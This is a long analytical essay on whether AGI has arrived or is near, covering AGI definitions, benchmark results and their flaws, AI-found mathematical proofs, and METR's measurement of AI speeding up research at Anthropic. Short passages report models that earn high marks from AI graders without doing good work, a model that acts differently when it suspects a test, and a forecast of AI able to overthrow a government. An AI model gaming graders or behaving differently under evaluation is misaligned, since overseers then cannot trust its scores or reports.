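In his July keynote, Narayanan agreed in one sense with people who say AGI is already here. He thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved, as people remove the obstacles to using them.

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego make a more direct claim. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that large language models are generally intelligent by the standards we apply to each other. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the comment, describes three levels of evidence:

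- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make.

The researchers say the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that nobody requires a person to reach the third. When critics object that models make things up, the researchers reply that people have false memories. They answer the objection that models have no body by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They treat speed and profitability as possible results of intelligence, not as part of its definition.

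In 2023, before the current models existed, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that chatbots were already general rather than narrow AI because they could attempt tasks their designers never had in mind. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite how little it could do.

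Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen's group has lowered the standard for AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that similar answers can come from very different processes. In one study, language models often rated news sources much as people did, but when there was little evidence, people withheld judgment while the models still gave confident verdicts.

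That study supports a good objection because it concerns behavior, and overconfidence matters in practice. The general point about processes is weaker. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered that if a system can pass a good test without being intelligent, the test needs fixing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the small share of firms with meaningful returns from AI as evidence against general intelligence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that inference fails, because low returns should be expected early on from any general-purpose technology, however capable.

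A philosophical reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen's group moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same, and asks the wrong question to begin with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion formally. It replaces "A is AGI" with

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T the set of tasks, μ how often each task comes up, Π the standard of performance, and B the resources the system may use. The paper argues that the claim has no definite meaning without μ, and that even a small change in μ can reverse the verdict.

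Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the mix of tasks used to test it. Suppose AGI means succeeding at 90% of tasks, and a system succeeds at 98% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. The system passes with 90.4% if four-fifths of the tasks are short, but fails with 88.5% if three-quarters are.

Chen's group specifies how well a system must perform to count as AGI, but not the mix of tasks, so people who assume different mixes can disagree about whether AGI exists and all be right. LEAP's definition mostly avoids this problem, so it is still possible to forecast when a system will meet it.

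## Whether today's test results show general ability

Every AI test covers a small sample of what people do for a living. Forecasters who expect AGI soon think that one underlying ability is raising all the scores and will carry over to work that no test covers. Skeptics think developers have made AI very good at the tasks that are easiest to train on and grade. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. He used AGI to mean an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and conceded that this leaves out most jobs.

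### Paid projects, graded by people

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) comes closest to measuring work itself. It consists of 240 projects that professional freelancers had already completed, such as floor plans, animated advertisements, 3D models of jewelry and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Programs can't reliably grade work such as a floor plan, so people do it. In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three graders compare the AI's files with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least as good. A project passes if a majority of the graders accept it, and the score is the share of projects that pass.

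The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5 in summer 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is a rise from 6 to 99 of the 240 projects in just over a year. About half of the rise came with Fable 5.2, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

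Some of the gain comes from giving the agents more money and help. In 2025 each agent could spend $30 per project. By summer 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticized the work until it approved it or the money ran out. The higher scores are still a fair guide to what AI can replace, since a firm could pay for the same help and even $150 is less than the median freelancer's price, but they are a less reliable guide to how much the models themselves improved.

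A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client and projects whose results take months to judge. Every project also comes with a written brief, whereas in a salaried job, working out what the brief should be is often the hard part.

The index also casts doubt on forecasts based on METR's time horizons. On RLI projects, AI is no less likely to succeed when the work takes a person longer. It can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. If length isn't what makes this work hard for AI, then extending METR's trend to year-long software projects doesn't help much in predicting when AI will master other jobs. The Center for AI Safety drew this conclusion from models that failed at least 84% of the projects, so the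 pattern may change as scores rise.

### Exams and a combined index

Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions from many disciplines, with short answers that a program can mark. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored only 8%, partly because the organizers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 74.2% when it can use tools. A person with that score would have more academic knowledge than anyone alive, but the test doesn't show whether they could do practical work such as running a small office.

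To combine many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from published scores, then rescales C and reports it. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it days later. The AI Futures Project had put the top score at 161 in August, so it rose almost as much in three months as it had previously been rising per year.

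Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so a single number can summarize many tests. This correlation is the best statistical evidence for a single general ability, and it counts against Hanson's view of intelligence as a collection of separate skills. But the same correlation would appear if every developer were improving many separate skills at once, as they all try to. The combined score also doesn't show what level AI would have to reach to do most human work.

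Models have not become better at saying "I don't know" as their scores on the index have risen. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses, instead of declining, on the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. In its autumn tests, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose two models each know 60% of the facts a job requires. The one that guesses 59% of the time will be wrong on about 24% of all questions, and the one that guesses 4% of the time on fewer than 2%. An employer could leave only the second one unsupervised. The low rates for Google's Gemini models suggest that developers can fix this problem, so it is weak evidence of any deep limit.

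### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure learning instead of knowledge. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI in simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. People solved all 135 games with no preparation.

Scoring depends on the number of moves, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The standard is the second-best of ten first-time human players, and the score for a level is

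(human moves / AI moves)²

up to a maximum of 1. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

| Model | Results from | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
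| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), except for the 97.7%, which is in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The two columns differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup it keeps only the notes it writes, while the developers' settings also preserve its earlier reasoning. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and were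 not designed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. On that view, the higher scores are legitimate and the test is essentially solved.

These results also bear on LeCun's claim that LLMs lack a world model. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how, in the spring, models identified what single moves did but couldn't use this to work out how the game worked, and often misidentified it as Tetris or Breakout. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing out each game's rules in its own shorthand and using them to plan, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer moves than the median person. Rules used this way are a world model in LeCun's sense, although a game of colored squares is much easier to predict than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

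### How scores mislead

A model can do well on a test for reasons mostly unrelated to its ability. The best-known reason is contamination, where the questions or answers were in the model's training data. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented contamination for many widely used tests. RLI's organizers keep 230 of the 240 projects private for this reason.

Developers can also train a model toward a test's format without seeing its questions. Claude Opus 5 was the first big success on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On Witness, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less, and it did worse than the predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Training for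 the test's format would produce this pattern, though the pattern doesn't prove that Anthropic did so.

The older ARC-AGI-2 has a similar weakness. Its organizers intended it to measure general reasoning. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading LLM, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, though nobody would call that model general.

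When the best models score close to 100% on a test, it is saturated and can no longer be used to rank them. ARC-AGI-3 reached that point in about six months. Scores can rise very suddenly. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* points out that most tests have less spread between easy and hard questions than their makers think. If nearly all the questions are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. A jump from 8% to 80% is therefore weaker evidence of fast progress than it seems.

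Other problems make scores too low. Safety filters sometimes pass a question to a weaker model, which happened on roughly 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI. A model may also behave differently because it identifies the situation as a possible test. In a simulated vending business, Fable 5.2 treated customer complaints and supplier failures as traps, ordered too cautiously and missed bulk discounts.

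### New ideas in mathematics

Unsolved problems avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody can leak an answer that doesn't exist yet. In June 2026, againstmoloch wrote in *AI Radar #31* that AI did best on problems close to published work and had limited ability to break new ground, a view that was still reasonable then but out of date by the end of November.

The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Because a leading mathematician took part, the proof is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone.

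Several other results say more about where the ideas came from:

- **Matrix multiplication.** OpenAI's AI proved that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Many researchers had expected n². A search for faster methods can't establish the "no fewer" part, which requires an argument that covers every possible method.
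- **The Jacobian conjecture.** A counterexample found with Fable showed that this old conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.
- **3-SAT.** OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the belief that this basic logic problem needs exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) says that a model found the core method with no human input. People posted simpler proofs within days, so the missing idea was apparently within human reach.
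- **Elliptic curves.** AI-assisted searches raised a long-standing record for how rich a curve's solutions can be, but they used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026).

Only the elliptic curve example fits the old view that AI just applies known methods with more patience. AI can now find new ideas, at least ones that answer a question someone has already stated precisely. As Ord had argued, whether it can pose questions worth answering is still open. ARC Prize's organizers likewise say that leading models can exhaustively work through an open problem once someone has formalized it, and they are designing ARC-AGI-4 to test what they call the "invention gap."

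### Cheap checking as an explanation

Mathematics is also where checking an answer is cheapest, and this is the basis of the main rival reading of the scores. A researcher at Redwood Research separates three kinds of task:

1. Software tasks that the AI can check easily and cheaply while it works.
2. Tasks that a developer can grade during training, but that the AI can't easily check for itself.
3. Tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

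When work is easy to check, the developer can reward correct answers during training, and the AI can later write its own tests and keep fixing its work until it passes them. This ability to fix mistakes matters a lot on long projects. If an AI gets each step of a 100-step project right 99% of the time, it will finish without an error only 37% of the time. If it can catch and repair 95% of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 95%, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

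This fits what the Redwood researcher saw in early 2026. On easily checked software tasks that needed few new ideas, the 50% time horizon seemed about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the researcher had expected it to be four times as long. In the researcher's own trials, AI did the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. On an AI research problem that other people had already worked hard on, it did the equivalent of a few days to a little over a week, because it was bad at choosing which ideas to try. The researcher thinks the gap between the first kind of task and the second is much larger than the gap between the second and the third. If so, the main ability today's models lack is judging their own work.

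RLI provides direct evidence of this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human graders and tuned it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders had passed 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model in design software to notice this. Developers can train AI judges to use such software, so this weakness may not last.

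### Whether the gap is widening

If the rival reading is right, AI should be improving quickly on checkable tasks and slowly on everything else. Some results fit that pattern. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the specific requirements and Opus 5.5 met 61.2%. But when a judge compared the finished documents as wholes, Fable 5.2 was rated 15 points lower, equivalent to winning 48% of the comparisons. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, the score rose only from 6.4% to 7.2%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that is good at getting high marks from AI graders. Training against automatic graders could easily produce such a model.

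With a shortcut removed, scores on Anthropic's test of taste in AI safety research have been falling, to below chance. This is weaker evidence that models lack taste than it seems, because a model with no taste would score at chance. A score below chance means the models consistently disagree with the people who wrote the answer key, and Mowshowitz suggests that the answers may be partly a matter of opinion.

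The best evidence against a widening gap is RLI, where people do all the grading. One way to compare progress across tests is by the odds of success, or successes per failure. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the odds rose 2.6-fold on RLI, 1.4-fold on Humanity's Last Exam and 1.1-fold on the legal test. The largest and smallest gains are both on professional work, so "open-ended" may be too broad a category to have a single trend.

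OpenAI's data on its own research are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If success depended only on how easy the work is to check, agents should have done better at writing the code, unless testing it properly takes a lot of expensive hardware. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed legal assignments at more than twice Fable 5.2's rate. OpenAI supplied that figure and chose the comparison, but it suggests that progress on legal work hasn't stalled.

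### Results that would change minds

RLI will probably be the most informative measure in 2027. If the odds of success keep growing as fast as they did over the past year, its score will reach 90% around September. If the score is still below 60% at the end of 2027 and the Epoch index has kept climbing, people who expect AGI soon would have difficulty explaining the gap. It would mean that skill at exams and coding was not carrying over to ordinary commissioned work, even when the work was well specified.

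A score of 90% on RLI would weaken the skeptics' case but not refute it, because RLI leaves out clients who change their minds. Skeptics should be more impressed by a high score on a version that included such clients, or by a model that led on the Epoch index and also rarely guessed. In mathematics, the most revealing result would be an AI posing a question that mathematicians chose to spend years on.

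When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, which seemed to strongly support the skeptics for about four months. A low first score on ARC-AGI-4, due in the first quarter of 2027, should therefore change few people's views. A high first score would be much stronger evidence of general ability, because no developer will have had time to train for the format.

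## Whether AI will speed up its own development

Forecasters who agree about what today's AI can do may still predict AGI dates ten years apart, because they disagree about how much AI will contribute to AI research. If the contribution stays modest, progress will depend on people and chips, and a date around 2040 is reasonable. If AI takes over the research and each generation of systems builds the next one faster, AGI could arrive before 2030.

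### The feedback loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI came to help develop its own successors at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote code by hand. They then started copying short snippets from chatbots, and since 2025 coding agents have written and edited whole files. The company's research produces better models, which then do more of the work of developing the next ones.

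Using AI to do AI research makes progress accelerate only if each gain in ability adds more research than the next gain requires. Each gain takes more research than the last because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first.

To write this as a formula, suppose that AI does all the research, and that its ability has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research labor. Let g be the factor by which a doubling in ability multiplies research output. Let d be the factor by which the next doubling needs more research than the last. Then

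time for next doubling = time for last doubling × d / g

and the loop speeds up only if g > d. If the first doubling takes 12 months, some invented values give these results:

| g | d | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |
| 1.46 | 1.5 | 12 months | 12.3 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| 1.46 | 1.2 | 12 months | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 |

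If research needed only labor, g would be 2. But researchers also need chips for their experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labor then multiplies output by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. In the table, this is enough to turn a loop that speeds up (first row) into one that slows down (third row).

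The pattern in the first row can't continue forever, since it would produce infinitely many doublings within four years. At some point d must rise above g, and much of the disagreement is about how much AI will have improved by then.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls an acceleration "self-sustaining" when AI is enough to speed up progress without growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee this. In the second and third rows of the table, AI does all the research and progress still slows.

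However, AGI could arrive early without a self-sustaining loop. Kwa says that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually even if nothing else changes. As long as compute keeps growing, AI's help only has to add to this growth in research input.

### The work that AI leaves to people

AI doesn't yet do all the research, and the remaining human work limits the total speed-up. Take a project that needs ten months. If AI makes 80% of the work 20 times faster, eight of those months shrink to 0.4. The other two months don't change, so the project takes 2.4 months and goes only about 4.2 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by

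1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI did 80% of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only five times faster. If AI did 95% of the work, at 20 times human speed, the project would go about 10 times faster. Once AI is fast, the project's speed depends more on which tasks AI still can't do than on making AI faster.

This objection is strong against the claim that AI will compress a decade of progress into a few months while people still do a fifth of the work. It is much weaker against AGI by 2030, because making four years of progress in one year would still move most forecasts much earlier.

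The calculation also assumes that researchers can't substitute one kind of work for another. Kwa tested this assumption using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double a researcher's output and the amount of code produced. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, either researchers have found ways to use extra code in place of other work, or a lot of the code isn't worth much. Kwa has seen such low-value code at METR, where someone redid a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check.

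The human share of the work seems to be largely judgment. Thompson's *The five most important debates in AI right now* describes a July study in which AI agents couldn't tell when they had solved a problem well enough and didn't abandon unpromising approaches. The same team got similar results with newer models in September. However, Anthropic looked at cases where a researcher had made a mistake and found that Claude's ability to suggest a better direction roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. That is progress, but improving on a decision already known to be bad is easier than consistently making good decisions.

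### Whether chips limit experiments

Even an AI with excellent judgment would have to test its ideas by training models. Some researchers think this need for experiments limits progress more than anything else, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and a million AI systems doing research would still have to share the same chips. Others reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, learn more from small ones, and can write code that uses each chip more efficiently.

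Past data don't settle whether AI will speed up its own development. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labor can replace compute in research. In one version of its economic model, labor and compute were substitutes, so a fixed stock of chips would not hold AI back much. In a second version, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, they were complements, so extra labor would soon stop helping. The dataset is small, and nobody had yet seen labor grow a hundredfold while compute stayed fixed.

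Training data could be another limit, but Patel argues that AI could supply most of what is missing. Most of the past gains in data came from filtering and artificial text, which took no expertise beyond machine learning, so an AI that was good at machine learning could probably do that work too.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best measurement so far of how much AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

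METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

The result depends quite heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do.

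Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR got a higher figure because it had data on models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. These unreleased models count against Hanson's suggestion of a one-time jump, though outsiders can't check the data. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could believe that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

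METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But reasoning models can't explain much of METR's result, because they first appeared in 2024, during METR's baseline period, and if anything made the baseline faster.

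Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff saw "signs of life." METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and found no significant ones for the next 12 months. This finding is directly relevant to the dispute about chips, but METR said it was not confident in it, and its view had changed several times during the assessment.

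### Missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to estimate g and d.

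Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to take the published conclusions partly on trust. One reason to trust them is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have shown whether the conclusions were right.

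The assessment also can't show that the loop is self-sustaining. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout, even if it didn't grow faster than before. A doubled pace is consistent with both the early stage of a self-sustaining loop and an AI-driven gain in researchers' productivity that would soon reach the limits of what chips allow.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. Kwa reports that in April 2026 the company said it was "well short" of such a doubling. Early in November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an amended filing on 10 November said Anthropic had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current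 models.

In an assessment published a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the assessment covered only Mythos 5.2 and the filing covered the progress Anthropic expects.

A company that waits for proof that AI is speeding up its own development will probably act late. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted it had not always noticed a significant acceleration promptly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research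 group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The declaration gives forecasters little beyond METR's report. It shows that people with access to the hidden evidence expect the speed-up to continue, but Anthropic did not publish a probability or the forecast behind the declaration.

Kwa thinks the threshold is too high to serve as an early warning. By Greenblatt's rule, AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research, which would mean automating more than 90% of coding. Growth in compute doesn't count toward the threshold. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be moving about five times as fast by the time Anthropic reached the threshold.

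### What staff report and what experiments measure

Estimates of how much AI helps with its own development differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they measure different things. The differences affect the AI Futures Project's uplift model, which uses such estimates as its starting point.

| Evidence | What it measures | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Each person's own guess about their productivity | About 12x |
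| Anthropic's code records, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per person per day | 8x |
| Kwa's estimate from those records | A researcher's useful output | About 2.5x |
| METR's assessment, October 2026 | The pace of the whole company's progress, from all causes | About 2x |
| METR's trial with open-source developers, early 2025 | Time taken to finish real tasks | About 20% slower with AI |

The 12x figure is for staff using Anthropic's best internal model. The Indian Express reports that it is double the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Under Greenblatt's rule, if AI really multiplied every researcher's output by 12, the company's progress should have been about 3.9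 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticized the sample size and the wording of the questions, and noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. The clearest example is METR's own 2025 trial, which randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The slowdown is out of date, because the models were much weaker then and some of the developers had little practice with them, but people may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

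METR hasn't been able to repeat the trial properly because too many developers now refuse to work without AI. Their refusal is some evidence that AI speeds up their work, though people also avoid tedious work when the alternative is no faster.

Kwa bases his estimate on how much code researchers produce rather than on how fast they feel. If coding was half the job and AI helped with nothing else, an eightfold increase in code implies that a researcher's total output rose by a factor of √8, or 2.8. But AI tends to write longer code. In METR's trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 before taking the square root lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa settles on 2.5, which by Greenblatt's rule would make the whole company's research about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to what METR found months later by a different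 method, although both results come from people at METR and neither is precise.

### Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's reply

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is speeding up research but doubts that this will lead to runaway acceleration. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo on 27 November, he gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years that produces AI better than any human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarizes his position as about a 20% chance before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

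Erdil doubts that an intelligence explosion would happen with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. AI would have to keep finding ways to use both better, through improvements of many orders of magnitude, until it made something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to consider that likely.

Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear because automated researchers would work on them too. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is also much more worried than Erdil. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one in three chance that,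 without a slowdown, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

METR's findings support the first half of Kokotajlo's argument better than the second. AI is clearly taking over more of the research, but no public evidence shows how far the feedback loop would go once AI did all of it. Ten years of progress in six months is a 20-fold speed-up. By Greenblatt's rule, that would take about 230 times as much research labor on the same chips, which is far outside the range where anyone has tested the rule.

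Erdil's standard is also much higher than an early arrival of AGI requires. By the same rule, a fourfold speed-up would take only about 12 times the labor. A few years at that pace could be enough to reach AGI by the early 2030s, though it would not be an explosion.

The two forecasts also show how much of the gap between 2030 and 2040 comes from this one question. Suppose an explosion would bring full automation almost at once. Erdil's figures then imply a 20% chance by the end of 2028 and, to reach 50% by the end of 2040, about 3.8% in each later year. Keep the later chance the same and change only the first number:

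| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median for full automation |
| --- | --- |
| 20% (Erdil) | 2040 |
| 35% | 2035 |
| 50% | End of 2028 |

Patel had expected a sharper disagreement. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so a median forecast of 2040 doesn't imply a belief that progress will soon stall.

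### Measurements that would settle it

The easiest useful measurement would be how Anthropic's researchers spend their time. In Kwa's model, if they now spend less than about 17% of it coding, then coding and the rest of the job are strong complements, and the human share of the work is a serious bottleneck. If they spend as much time coding as before, or more, then extra code is replacing other work, and the human share is less of a bottleneck than the simple calculation suggests.

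A company could test how much compute limits AI research by giving several teams the same AI model and research problem, but letting some of them use four times as much compute. Greenblatt's rule predicts that those teams would progress about 1.9 times as fast. If they did hardly better, compute would matter less than the rule assumes, and a software loop could go further. METR's fixed research task, which was used to compare two models over eight hours, could be a starting point, though the problems would have to be longer and more varied.

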